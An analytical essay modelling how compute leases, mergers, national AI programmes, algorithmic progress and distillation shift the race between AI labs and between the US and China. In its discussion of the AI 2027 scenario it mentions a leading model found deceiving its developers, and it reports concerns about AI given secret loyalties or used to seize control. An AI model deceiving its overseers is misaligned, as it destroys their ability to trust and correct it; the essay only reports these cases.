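The deal soon grew. On 20 May, Anthropic's Tom Brown said the company would also take newer GB200 chips in Colossus 2 throughout June (HotHardware, *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*). Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's IPO filing, which gives the price as $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings and finds that the deal covered about 325,000 GPUs by 12 June. If the extra 100,000 or so were all GB200s, which Epoch AI counts as 2.53 H100s each, Anthropic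 was renting some 535,000 H100-equivalents from SpaceX. That would make k about 1.26 and the saving eleven weeks.

By October, Anthropic expected to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX finished delivering the compute in December. At June's price per unit of compute, that would buy 1.3 million H100-equivalents. Adding them to a fleet that had otherwise tripled over the year would make k about 1.37. OpenAI would still lead by roughly three weeks, or by more if SpaceX charged more for the later chips.

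### Chips that stay the same while everything else grows

The step-factor formula treats a jump as permanent, so a follower that doubles its compute always has twice as much as it would have had otherwise. But Colossus 1 holds a fixed number of chips. If the rest of Anthropic's fleet kept tripling every year, the site's share of the total would fall from 13% in June 2026 to 5% a year later and under 2% the year after that. The site is also becoming smaller relative to the chip industry's output. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, so Colossus 1 equals less than two weeks of Broadcom's TPU shipments.

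A fixed block changes the arithmetic considerably. If it adds (k − 1)·C to the follower's compute and never grows, it contributes (k − 1)·C·t operations in t years. Meanwhile the leader's advantage from the two growing fleets is (r − 1)·(C/g)·e^(gt). The follower is ahead only while

(k − 1) · gt > (r − 1) · e^(gt).

The minimum of e^(gt)/(gt) is e, or about 2.72, at gt = 1. To change the winner, the block must therefore be more than 2.72 times the initial gap in chips between the two projects. For a ratio of 1.46, k must exceed 2.26, which in June 2026 would have meant eight or nine sites like Colossus 1. A fixed block that doubled Anthropic's fleet would never change the winner at that ratio.

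Even a block of compute large enough to overtake the leader puts the follower ahead only temporarily. With k at 3, the follower's total exceeds the leader's from 3.5 to 25 months after the jump. A leader that would have finished in the third year still wins, so a follower can buy a fixed block too early as well as too late.

By this calculation, Colossus 1 saves much less than six or seven weeks. The time saved is (1/g) · ln[1 + (k − 1)·gt·e^(−gt)], where t is the time from the jump to the follower's finish. The saving peaks at about two and a half weeks, when the follower finishes eleven months after the jump. If the follower finishes three years after, the saving is six days.

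Whether the higher or lower figure is right depends on whether the chips help Anthropic get more chips. Anthropic used them to serve subscribers, whose payments help to buy more. The SpaceX contract also grew. Its monthly fee rose 2.48-fold between the June and December terms, while a fleet that triples yearly grows 1.73-fold in six months. So far, the rented block has at least kept pace with that exponential trend.

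The added capacity may not last. Either Anthropic or SpaceX can cancel with 90 days' notice after minimum periods that end in January and March 2027. Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that all the capacity could be gone by the end of May 2027. The operations Anthropic had completed on those chips would still count toward its cumulative total, but as a shrinking share.

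### Chips taken from a rival

Anthropic leased Colossus 1 from a competitor, SpaceXAI, so the lease could both increase Anthropic's compute and reduce SpaceXAI's. If SpaceXAI's fleet was also tripling from its December level, it had some 970,000 H100-equivalents by June, and giving up Colossus 1 left it with 72% of them. The ratio of Anthropic's compute to SpaceXAI's then rises from 1.9 to 3.1, and Anthropic's eventual lead grows from seven months to more than twelve. More than three and a half of the five months gained come from SpaceXAI's loss, because the same chips are a larger share of its smaller fleet.

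SpaceXAI probably lost less than this. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* quotes Musk saying that the company had already moved its training to Colossus 2. Colossus 1 had also been difficult to use. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that SpaceX ran into communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link the site to its other data centres.

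SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) lists H100, H200 and newer GB200 chips at Colossus 1. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* gives this mixture as the reason the site couldn't train Grok but suited inference. In a large training run, chips repeatedly exchange results, so fast ones have to wait for slow ones. In inference, separate groups of chips can answer separate customers' requests. The site may therefore have been worth more to Anthropic than to its owner.

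Leasing out Colossus 1 also earns its owner about $850 million of the $1.25 billion monthly fee in the June terms, if Anthropic pays the same for every GPU. Epoch AI estimates that the site cost $12.9 billion to build, so about fifteen months' rent would cover a replacement, before power and other running costs. SpaceX is making a business of leasing compute. Google agreed to pay it $920 million a month from October 2026, provided that SpaceX delivered 110,000 GPUs by the end of September, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*.

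The lease increased Anthropic's compute without reducing OpenAI's. But SpaceX told the US securities regulator that it could easily find other customers if Anthropic left. If OpenAI had rented Colossus 1 instead, it would have had 1.61 times Anthropic's compute rather than 1.28 times. That difference amounts to eleven weeks in the race, so when chips are scarce, keeping them from the leader can matter almost as much as having them. A follower that could take chips directly from the leader would need only half as many to draw level, or about 440,000 instead of 870,000 in June 2026.

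### Signed capacity and running chips

Colossus 1 was unusual because its chips were already installed and powered. Most of the capacity in Anthropic's larger 2026 contracts did not exist when it signed them. Tom's Hardware compiled the terms in the table from Anthropic's October IPO filing.

| Supplier | Chips | Amount | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google TPUs | about $161 billion | some in 2026, more from 2027 |
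| TPU suppliers, including Google | Google TPUs | $125–150 billion (estimate) | delivery 2028–2031 |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia | up to $120.5 billion | full capacity December 2026 |
| Google | Google TPUs | at least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Amazon | Trainium and others | at least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | Nvidia | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 |
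| Nscale | Nvidia | up to $44.6 billion | into 2033 |
| Lambda | Nvidia | about $41.3 billion | into 2034 |
| AMD | AMD | over $20 billion | first capacity 2027 |

Of these, only the SpaceXAI agreements let Anthropic leave simply by giving notice. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reported that an amended filing in November put the company's commitments at about $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing.

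On 6 April, Anthropic (2026) announced "multiple gigawatts" of TPU capacity from Google and Broadcom, with the first chips due in 2027, at least nine months after signing. A Broadcom filing put the capacity at 3.5 gigawatts, according to heise online's *Anthropic wants over 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity with Google's TPUs*. A month later, Anthropic described the agreement as 5 gigawatts. The Amazon agreement, also from April, starts sooner. Anthropic expected meaningful capacity within three months and nearly 1 of a possible 5 gigawatts by the end of the year.

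By October, Anthropic had contracts for 15 gigawatts. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) could match only 5.9 to 9.6 gigawatts of this to particular sites. Chips that have left the factory may not be running yet either. Epoch AI's models allow six weeks to six months between Nvidia's sale of a chip and its first use.

Delay weakens a jump in two ways. The follower has to sign earlier to meet the deadline, and its fleet grows before the chips arrive, so the order adds a smaller share to it. Suppose Anthropic orders as much compute as it has on the day of signing. If the chips ran at once, k would be 2. If they arrive nine months later, a fleet that triples yearly has grown 2.3-fold, and k is only 1.44. Anthropic needs 1.46 to pass OpenAI, so the delay makes the order slightly too small.

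Contracts like these also make up a company's ordinary growth. To triple its compute in 2026, Anthropic had to add about 2.4 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's gigawatt would supply about 750,000 of them at the efficiency of its Trainium2 chips, and SpaceX perhaps 1.3 million by December. Together they make up most of the total. The estimates of k above assume that Anthropic would have kept tripling its compute without SpaceX. That assumption may be wrong, in which case the lease kept Anthropic on its trend rather than lifting it above the trend.

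### Moving chips from customers to research

A developer can also raise its research compute without new chips, by serving fewer customers. The step factor is the new research share divided by the old one. Anthropic already spent at least 66% of its compute budget on research and internal use, so it could multiply its research compute by at most 1.52. Ending free access to Claude, which used about 7% of the budget, would give a factor of up to 1.11. If compute triples every year, ending free access would save up to five weeks of research, not much less than Colossus 1 would save at its most valuable.

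OpenAI has more compute than Anthropic that it could move from serving customers to research. If half its compute serves customers, as Epoch AI estimated for 2025, OpenAI could double its research compute. Its research compute is now only 1.11 times Anthropic's, so Anthropic would win if it moved all its compute to research at least 2.6 months before OpenAI would finish and OpenAI did not respond. But if OpenAI also switched immediately, the ratio would return to 1.46, leaving Anthropic further behind than if neither had switched.

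Neither could keep this up for long. Anthropic's customers paid it $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and most of its contracts commit it to years of payments. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five contracts with the largest stated amounts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered. A full switch makes sense only for a developer that believes the target is months away.

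Anthropic assigned the new capacity from Colossus 1 to subscribers. Research may still have benefited, because the company runs its compute as one shared pool, and serving subscribers on the Memphis chips can free chips elsewhere. If the lease had freed as many H100-equivalents as it added, Anthropic's research compute would have risen by 22%, worth up to nine and a half weeks. The actual gain was smaller because subscribers with doubled limits used some of the new capacity.

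## Merging projects into one national programme

When Anthropic leased Colossus 1, it gained only chips. A merger with another developer would also have brought that developer's models, data, experimental results and staff, and left Anthropic with one fewer rival. The merged company would have had the partner's future chip purchases as well, so the added compute would have kept growing, unlike a fixed amount of rented compute.

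In the largest mergers under discussion, a government would bring its country's leading AI projects under one management, as the United States did with atomic research in the Manhattan Project.

### Whether past work adds up

When two projects merge, their compute always adds up, but the operations they have already completed may not. If they ran different experiments, the merged project has both sets of results. If they trained similar models and discovered the same tricks, the second set of results adds almost nothing.

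Suppose a merger multiplies a follower's compute by k, and everyone's compute grows at the rate g. If past operations pool fully, the merged project has completed

(C/g) · k · e^(gt)

operations after t years, where C is the follower's compute before the merger. The leader has completed (C/g) · r · e^(gt). The follower therefore leads from the first day whenever k is greater than r, and the merger saves ln(k)/g years however close the target is.

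If the partner's past operations only duplicate the follower's, the merger has the same effect as a jump in the follower's compute, and it must happen by the same deadline before the leader finishes.

Suppose Anthropic had merged with Meta Superintelligence Labs at the end of 2025. Together they would have had 2.19 million H100-equivalents, giving a k of 1.84, compared with a ratio of 1.46 between OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose also that all compute triples yearly and that OpenAI is six months from the target.

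| | Anthropic or merged project finishes after | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No merger | 10.2 months | OpenAI wins by 4.2 months |
| Merger, past work duplicated | 6.6 months | OpenAI wins by almost three weeks |
| Merger, past work pooled | 3.5 months | Merged project wins by 2.5 months |

If Meta's past work had only duplicated Anthropic's, the two would have had to merge nearly nine months before OpenAI's finish to win. Real mergers would fall between full duplication and none. In this example, the merged project wins if at least 23% of Meta's past operations taught it something Anthropic didn't already know, and it leads from the first day if at least 56% did.

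The share probably depends on which project absorbs the other. A follower learns a lot by taking over a more advanced project, while a leader that takes over a follower gets chips and staff but has already done much of the follower's work itself.

### The two mergers in AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027* includes one merger of AI projects in the United States and one in China. The leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, are both trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

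In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China merges its AI projects first. Beijing begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026. Companies share their algorithms, data and chips, and over the following year the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent. China has about 12% of the world's AI compute at that point, and the collective uses almost half of it. By August 2027 China's share has fallen to 10%, but DeepCent uses nearly all of it.

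The American merger happens in November 2027, in the ending where OpenBrain slows down after discovering that its best model is deceiving it. The president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of world compute rises from 20% to 50%. Another 20% is in the United States but stays outside the project, because it is scattered among small clusters, runs critical services or is too hard to secure.

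Converting these shares into months requires the growth rate each project would have had without the merger. The table uses the forecast's worldwide rate of 2.25-fold a year for the Chinese mergers, because Dean expected China's share of the world's stock to stay roughly constant. For OpenBrain, it uses the leading company's rate of 3.4-fold a year.

| Merger | Share of world compute before | After | Step factor k | Months saved if past work pools |
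|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Chinese AGI work, end of 2024 to end of 2027 | 2–3% | 12% | 4–6 | 21–27 |
| DeepCent's collective, mid-2026 to August 2027 | about 6% | about 10% | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| OpenBrain, November 2027 | 20% | 50% | 2.5 | 9 |

The first row, from Dean's forecast, covers more than a merger. Much of the increase comes from Chinese companies moving chips to AGI from other work, such as recommending videos and products. The starting point is also uncertain. Dean gives it as 2% in one place and 3% in another, and elsewhere puts the share of China's compute already devoted to AGI at 40%, rising to 90%. With those last figures, k is only 2.25, which equals one year of growth when compute grows 2.25-fold a year.

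DeepCent's gain could also be smaller than the figure in the second row. A footnote in the scenario puts 60% of Chinese compute inside the central development zone in August 2027, with another 15% working for DeepCent elsewhere. That would give DeepCent 7.5% of the world's compute rather than 10%, and cut the gain to a little over three months.

The merger saves OpenBrain nine months only if the companies' past work can be combined, which is doubtful. In July 2027 the trailing American companies are only approaching what OpenBrain's automated programmer could do in January, so OpenBrain has little to learn from them. If their past work adds nothing, the saving depends on how soon the race ends. The scenario's first superintelligent model arrives in April 2028, five months after the merger. Under the basic model, OpenBrain would have needed 9.6 months without the extra chips, so the merger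 saves 4.6 months.

In the scenario, AI systems do most of the research, so the pace depends on more than compute. OpenBrain gives up its lead by retraining a safer but weaker model, and in December 2027 it is level with DeepCent, despite having five times as much compute. By February 2028, OpenBrain's AI speeds up research 200-fold and DeepCent's 150-fold. The merger makes up for the slowdown, but leaves OpenBrain with only a narrow lead.

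The order of the mergers matters too, because the American merger undoes only part of what China gained by merging first. If Chinese AGI work had stayed at 2–3% of world compute, OpenBrain would have had seven to ten times as much in August 2027. After the Chinese merger, OpenBrain has only twice as much, and the American merger raises that to five times.

### How much a real programme could pool

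The five American labs that Epoch AI surveyed had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2025, 3.5 times OpenAI's fleet. With all their compute tripling every year, a merger around OpenAI would have saved nearly fourteen months if the labs could have pooled their past work. It would have saved about seven months if the other four labs' past work had only duplicated OpenAI's and OpenAI had been a year from the target.

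A government could also add money. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* considered spending at the Apollo programme's peak share of US GDP, 0.8%, which is about $244 billion a year today. Three years of that spending would pay for a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10^29 operations, roughly two years earlier than otherwise expected. At 40% utilisation, such a run needs about 35 million H100-equivalents. The five labs together would have that many by August 2027 if their compute tripled yearly from its 2025 level.

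Public money matters less than it would have a few years ago. Yearly investment in AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so a new programme on the scale of Apollo would add only about a quarter to it. The same analysis found that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the frontier labs. A government willing to requisition chips from cloud companies and their customers could therefore pool much more compute than the labs have, though this would do considerable harm to everyone using those chips.

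### The case for and against a single Western project

The most careful discussion of such a merger is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar. It starts by suggesting that speeding up American AI development could, paradoxically, make the race with China less intense. Pooling compute would lengthen the US lead, so the US could slow down later and still stay ahead, when its AI is somewhere between human level and superintelligence and safety work is most valuable.

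But China might respond by centralising too, perhaps faster and more efficiently. It might also try to slow the United States, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips used for AI. Inside the merged project, bureaucracy could slow decisions, and fewer independent teams might produce fewer new ideas. A single project would probably be harder to steal from, but China would have more reason to try.

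Even a longer lead might not result in a pause. If the government had justified the merger as necessary to beat China, slowing down at the crucial moment could be politically harder than before. The extra months of lead would then bring AGI sooner without making it safer.

Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the overall effect of centralising is very unclear. Their tentative best guess is that it would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power in one project closely tied to the government. With no competitor to expose them, a small group could more easily give the AI secret loyalties or use it to seize control. Davidson and Hadshar also think regulation could restrain racing between Western companies without a merger.

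One of their proposals would directly limit a leader's advantage by requiring the leading company to sell its rivals the weights (the trained parameters) of any model that used a tenth or less of the effective compute behind its best one. If compute triples and algorithms improve 3.5-fold each year, effective compute grows about tenfold a year, so no rival that bought the weights would be much more than a year behind.

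### When the other side merges too

Forethought's analysis doesn't put numbers on these effects, but the basic model can. If the leader's merger multiplies its compute by kL and the follower's counter-merger multiplies its own by kF, the lead changes by

ln(kL/kF) / g years,

provided that past work pools on both sides. The counter-merger cancels the gain exactly when the two factors are equal.

The table shows the US lead in months if compute triples yearly. It assumes that a US company goes from 20 units of compute to 50 by merging, as in *AI 2027*, and that China has 10 units in total. Before any merger, China's largest project has half the country's compute in the first column of results and a quarter in the second.

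| | Largest Chinese project has half | Largest Chinese project has a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side merges | 15.1 | 22.7 |
| Only the US merges | 25.2 | 32.7 |
| Both merge | 17.6 | 17.6 |

Once both sides have merged their projects, the lead depends only on each side's total compute. In the first case, the United States gains ten months by merging, then loses 7.6 of them when China merges too. In the second, it ends up five months worse off than if neither had merged, because China had more scattered compute to combine. A US government considering a merger should therefore ask how fragmented Chinese AI development is, and whether China would centralise anyway. If it would, merging leaves the United States ten months better off than not merging.

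A lead of 17.6 months is still long. With five times the compute, the United States would stay ahead after a counter-merger unless China made up the difference through better algorithms or theft. This fits Forethought's caveat that centralising looks better if China can't get enough compute to compete.

### How much inefficiency a merger can bear

If the merged project makes only a fraction q of the usual progress per operation, its effective step factor is qk. In a long race the merger then saves ln(qk)/g years, which falls to zero when q falls to 1/k.

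For OpenBrain, with k at 2.5, the merger would do more harm than good only if it wasted more than 60% of the project's compute. If compute triples yearly, a 30% loss would cut the eventual saving from ten months to six. For the hypothetical merger of Anthropic and Meta, the break-even loss is 46%.

If China merges its own projects in response, there is much less room for inefficiency in the American merger. When China's largest project starts with half the national compute, the net American gain is a factor of only 1.25, so the gain disappears if the American merger loses 20% of its efficiency. If the Chinese merger loses the same share, the two losses cancel out and the gain remains.

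A national project would probably lose some effective compute because of its hardware alone. Its mixture of chips would be worse than Colossus 1's, because it would have to combine Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and several generations of Nvidia chips. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent has the same problem with its mix of Chinese and smuggled chips, but stolen American AI helps it fix most of it within about a month. A merger without such help would probably take longer.

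A critic of Davidson and Hadshar's analysis went further and argued that management matters more than pooled compute. Progress depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which experiments to run, how to debug training runs and how to keep code organised. A badly run project with ten times the budget could make less progress than a well-run one. A single national project would probably be worse run than the best of several competing companies, because competition reveals which of them is best.

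The authors replied that they had already listed bureaucracy and reduced innovation among the disadvantages, and agreed that centralising wouldn't necessarily speed up American development. They tentatively accepted that it was more likely to slow development down, but could imagine changing their minds if the central project had far more compute than any company.

The critic's objection depends on how much management varies between projects. Suppose progress per operation varies enough that a project one standard deviation above the median gets 2.2 times as much out of its compute as the median project. The best of five projects would then typically be about 2.5 times as productive as the median, enough to cancel the gain from OpenBrain's merger if the merged project is only of median quality. Differences that large are possible in research, but a merger built around the best-run company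 needn't fall to the median. OpenBrain's new leadership balances rival chief executives and government officials under the president. This is the kind of arrangement the critic had in mind, but in the scenario it doesn't slow the project.

### When the racers merge with each other

A merger between the two leading projects ends their race and makes the next project their rival. If OpenAI and Anthropic had merged at the end of 2025, they would have had 1.85 times Google DeepMind's compute. Assuming compute triples yearly, the lead over DeepMind would have grown from one month for OpenAI alone to as much as 6.7 months for the merged project. Varying only DeepMind's compute across Epoch AI's 90% interval gives the merged project a lead of between 1.5 and nearly twelve months.

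The merged project could use the time to slow down, but only until DeepMind caught up. To gain more time, it would have to bring in DeepMind, then the next company, and eventually China. At each step the remaining rival is further behind, but agreement is harder to reach.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a joint project between countries, modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that ran the first global communications satellites. The United States would hold 52% of the votes. The other founders would be its closest intelligence allies and the countries that supply essential chipmaking equipment and components. China would be invited to join later.

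Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10^27 operations without the project's approval. Anthropic's whole fleet of chips at the end of 2025 could have done that many in about three and a half weeks, so the limit would cover the work of every leading lab. The resulting monopoly would give the project room to slow down, and according to the proposal, even a few months' pause could be very valuable. The proposal's author is hesitant about it, partly because of bureaucracy and the concentration of power. If China refused to join, it would become the next rival, and the project could slow down only as much as its lead over China allowed.

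In *AI 2027*, diplomats consider a joint US–Chinese project in December 2027 but don't pursue it. Neither government wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither trusts the technical means of checking what the other is doing.

### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI's stated reason was that a race late in AGI development might leave no time for adequate safety precautions.

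Suppose a project of OpenAI's size is two years from the target when OpenAI joins it, and compute triples every year. The joint project would finish in 16.4 months if the two can pool their past work, or 17.6 months if they can't. It could spend six to eight months on safety and still finish on the original date. If it didn't use the time for safety, OpenAI's help would only have brought AGI forward.

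The trigger is also hard to apply when the labs are close together. By Epoch AI's median estimates, the five American labs were within eleven months of one another at the end of 2025. With that gap, when the first lab is two years from the target, the last is less than three years away. OpenAI would have to give up a race it was losing by a few months, based on its own judgement of a rival's chances and values.

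OpenAI's promise to step aside was still in the charter on its website in June 2026. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, from a coalition that opposed OpenAI's plans to become a conventional for-profit company, lists the whole charter, including this promise, as kept after the 2025 restructuring. But the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 leave the promise out, and Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside.

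OpenAI's leaders now describe a different future. That April its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared AGI to a "ring of power" and argued for sharing the technology widely so that nobody holds the ring. In November, Altman and Greg Brockman called for many companies to compete and succeed under common safety limits, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Such limits could slow every lab at once without requiring any of them to join a rival. A competitor deciding how fast to race would be unwise to count on OpenAI dropping out.

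## The United States and China, with a large compute gap and a lag of months

Measured by compute alone, the five leading American labs were within eleven months of one another at the end of 2025. Chinese labs should be much further behind, since a country with a tenth of the leader's compute is 25 months behind if compute triples every year. But on public tests, the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by three to seven months. The basic model correctly predicts that the United States leads, but it overestimates the lead by a factor of at least three and a half.

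### How large the compute gap is

The tenfold figure comes from Scott Alexander's November 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. Other estimates of the ratio range from five to about sixteen. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, a defence of the scenario *AI 2027*, estimates that the United States had 75% of the world's advanced chips in 2024 and China 15%, a ratio of five. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of seven. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the ratio at roughly sixteen.

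The most detailed public count is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which adds up China's chips by source. It finds about 900,000 H100-equivalents of Chinese-made chips, 460,000 of legal imports, 450,000 of smuggled chips and just over a million that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The total is 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, out of roughly 20 million worldwide. If American companies can use all the rest, they have about six times as much compute as Chinese companies. A companion article estimated how much compute China's models would need for training and serving users, and reached nearly the same total.

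Much of the disagreement comes from what each estimate counts. Without the chips rented abroad, ChinaTalk's ratio would rise from six to ten. The unit matters as well, because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share of the world's AI compute at 11.5% by power capacity but about 5% in H100-equivalents. If the United States has 70% by both measures, the ratio is about six by power capacity and about fourteen in H100-equivalents.

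The gap between individual labs can be wider than the gap between countries. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The largest sites differ by a similar factor. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

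### How far behind the models are

Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* calculated in December 2026 that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download. In October, Epoch AI had found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. 80,000 Hours reports that China's best models score about as well across dozens of tests as American ones did six and a half months earlier.

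These lags compare publicly available models, and American labs have stronger ones that they haven't released. If an American lab finishes a model four months before releasing it and a Chinese lab finishes one two months before release, a measured lag of six months is really a lag of eight. Test scores may also overstate the follower's abilities if it has tuned its models to well-known tests. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that a joint US–UK assessment found Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 significantly weaker in cyber capabilities than the newest American models, although K3 ranked highly on public leaderboards.

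Neither correction is likely to add eighteen months. Most of the discrepancy must come from something that the count of operations leaves out.

### Better algorithms for both sides

Better algorithms raise effective compute without adding chips. If they improve at a continuous yearly rate a, and both sides use the same ones, effective compute grows at g + a for each of them. The calendar lag is then

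ln(r) / (g + a) years.

The compute ratio r hasn't changed, but the leader passed the follower's present level more recently because progress is faster. The table below assumes that each year compute triples and algorithms improve 3.5-fold (Whitfill and colleagues' central estimate).

If the two sides share nothing, the lag stays at ln(r)/g. A follower that had to discover everything for itself would be as late with its algorithms as with its chips, because algorithm research also needs compute for experiments.

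| Compute ratio | Lag if the two sides share nothing | Lag if both use the same algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 months | 8 months |
| 7 | 21 months | 10 months |
| 10 | 25 months | 12 months |
| 16 | 30 months | 14 months |

With a tenfold compute ratio, shared algorithms account for more than half of the 25 months. Estimates based on time horizon are similar, with ten times the training compute worth about ten and a half months of progress at the 2019–2025 pace.

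However, the rate of algorithmic progress is very uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues' interval runs from 2-fold to 37-fold a year. A tenfold compute ratio implies a lag of fifteen months at the low end and six months at the high end, where shared algorithms would fully explain the observed lag.

At the central estimate, a lag of six and a half months corresponds to an effective compute ratio of 3.6. To keep the lag that short with a compute ratio of ten, a Chinese lab would need 2.8 times as much progress from each operation as its American rival. With a ratio of sixteen, it would need 4.5 times as much. If the true lag is only three months, it would need between five and six times as much at a ratio of ten and about nine times as much at a ratio of sixteen.

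The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reached a similar result from benchmark scores. According to Heffernan, it estimated that sixteen times the training compute would give the United States a lead of about thirteen months, and that Chinese labs make up roughly half of that lead by training on the outputs of American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, and thirteen to fourteen months behind if it couldn't follow closely.

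That article calls the advantage "drafting", after the cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader. Drafting includes reusing methods that American labs have already proved, as well as training on their outputs. Under the basic model, a follower that lost all of that would be well over fourteen months behind, because it would also lose the shared algorithms.

### Innovating, copying and distilling

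According to Epoch AI, a lab with a tenth of its rivals' compute can get more from each operation by developing better algorithms and data than they do, copying their innovations, or training on the outputs of their models. Each method helps the lab catch up only if it benefits that lab more than its rivals.

A shortage of compute gives a small lab some reason to innovate. The lab can try a risky method that might save a lot of compute, because a failure wastes far less than it would on a run many times larger. DeepSeek has produced several notable techniques under these conditions. But testing whether a method works at large scale takes a lot of compute, and some innovations, such as the Transformer architecture behind today's language models, help large training runs more than small ones. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay early-career researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting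 for living costs. Google and OpenAI, which both have a lot of compute, developed the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models. Epoch AI concludes that innovation is more likely to favour the labs with more chips.

Copying a system is quicker than developing it first, because its release proves that it can be done. Academics came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months and with about half the compute, before DeepMind had published the details. After OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, several labs followed within months. DeepSeek's version, R1, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10^25 for o1.

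However, even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. At the growth rates above, each month of delay in copying algorithms adds about half a month to the follower's lag. American labs can also read Chinese papers and inspect Chinese open-weight models, which offsets some of what China's labs gain.

Training on a stronger model's outputs, which the industry loosely calls distillation, probably helps the follower most. The leader has already done the experiments and training, and the follower needs only a sample of the answers. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens, or word fragments, of R1's output to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. The model with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97.3%, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 83.9%.

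On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the larger student scored 62.1% and the smaller one 33.8%, compared with R1's 71.5%. The gains therefore vary considerably by subject and are smaller for smaller students. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation reduces the compute needed for a broad range of abilities by a few-fold but not tenfold. This saving is about the size of the gap that shared algorithms don't explain.

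Even with distillation, reasoning models need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. A distilled model may do well on tests but poorly on tasks that depend on broad knowledge. The leader can also withhold its best model, leaving rivals to distill an older one.

### Can a follower overtake its teacher?

Copying brings a follower's algorithms up to the leader's level, and distillation does the same for its models, but neither gives the follower anything the leader lacks. If the leader has ten times the compute and both sides use the same methods, the follower stays behind no matter how fast it copies, and its progress slows if the leader's does. To pass the leader, it must find methods the leader doesn't have that are good enough to make up for the difference in chips.

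The counterargument is that a follower can also use the leader's model as a research tool, to write code, design experiments and produce practice problems, and then train a model that surpasses it. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, alleges that Chinese labs already use American models to speed up their AI research. Epoch AI grants that catching up makes overtaking easier. A follower six and a half months behind would need an innovation worth a factor of 3.6 to draw level, instead of one worth a factor of ten. Gains of that size can happen, since reasoning models gave a much larger boost than most innovations.

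But the leader can use the same model, and use it sooner. It may also have a better model in-house and the chips to run many more copies. Epoch AI expects this to matter more within a few years, and to widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stays the same. A follower could still overtake if it kept a breakthrough secret long enough to train a model with it, but secrecy is harder for labs that publish their weights and methods.

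### Why the gap in quality can shrink while the lag stays the same

An older analysis, by Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explains how efficiency gains can help a follower without removing the leader's advantage. In their model, an investment of i dollars buys b operations, and b operations produce a model with performance p:

b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i)).

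The function f_h describes hardware and improves as chips get cheaper, while f_a describes algorithms and improves as researchers find better methods. Together, these improvements have an "access effect", which lowers the cost of reaching a given performance, and a "performance effect", which raises the performance a given budget can buy.

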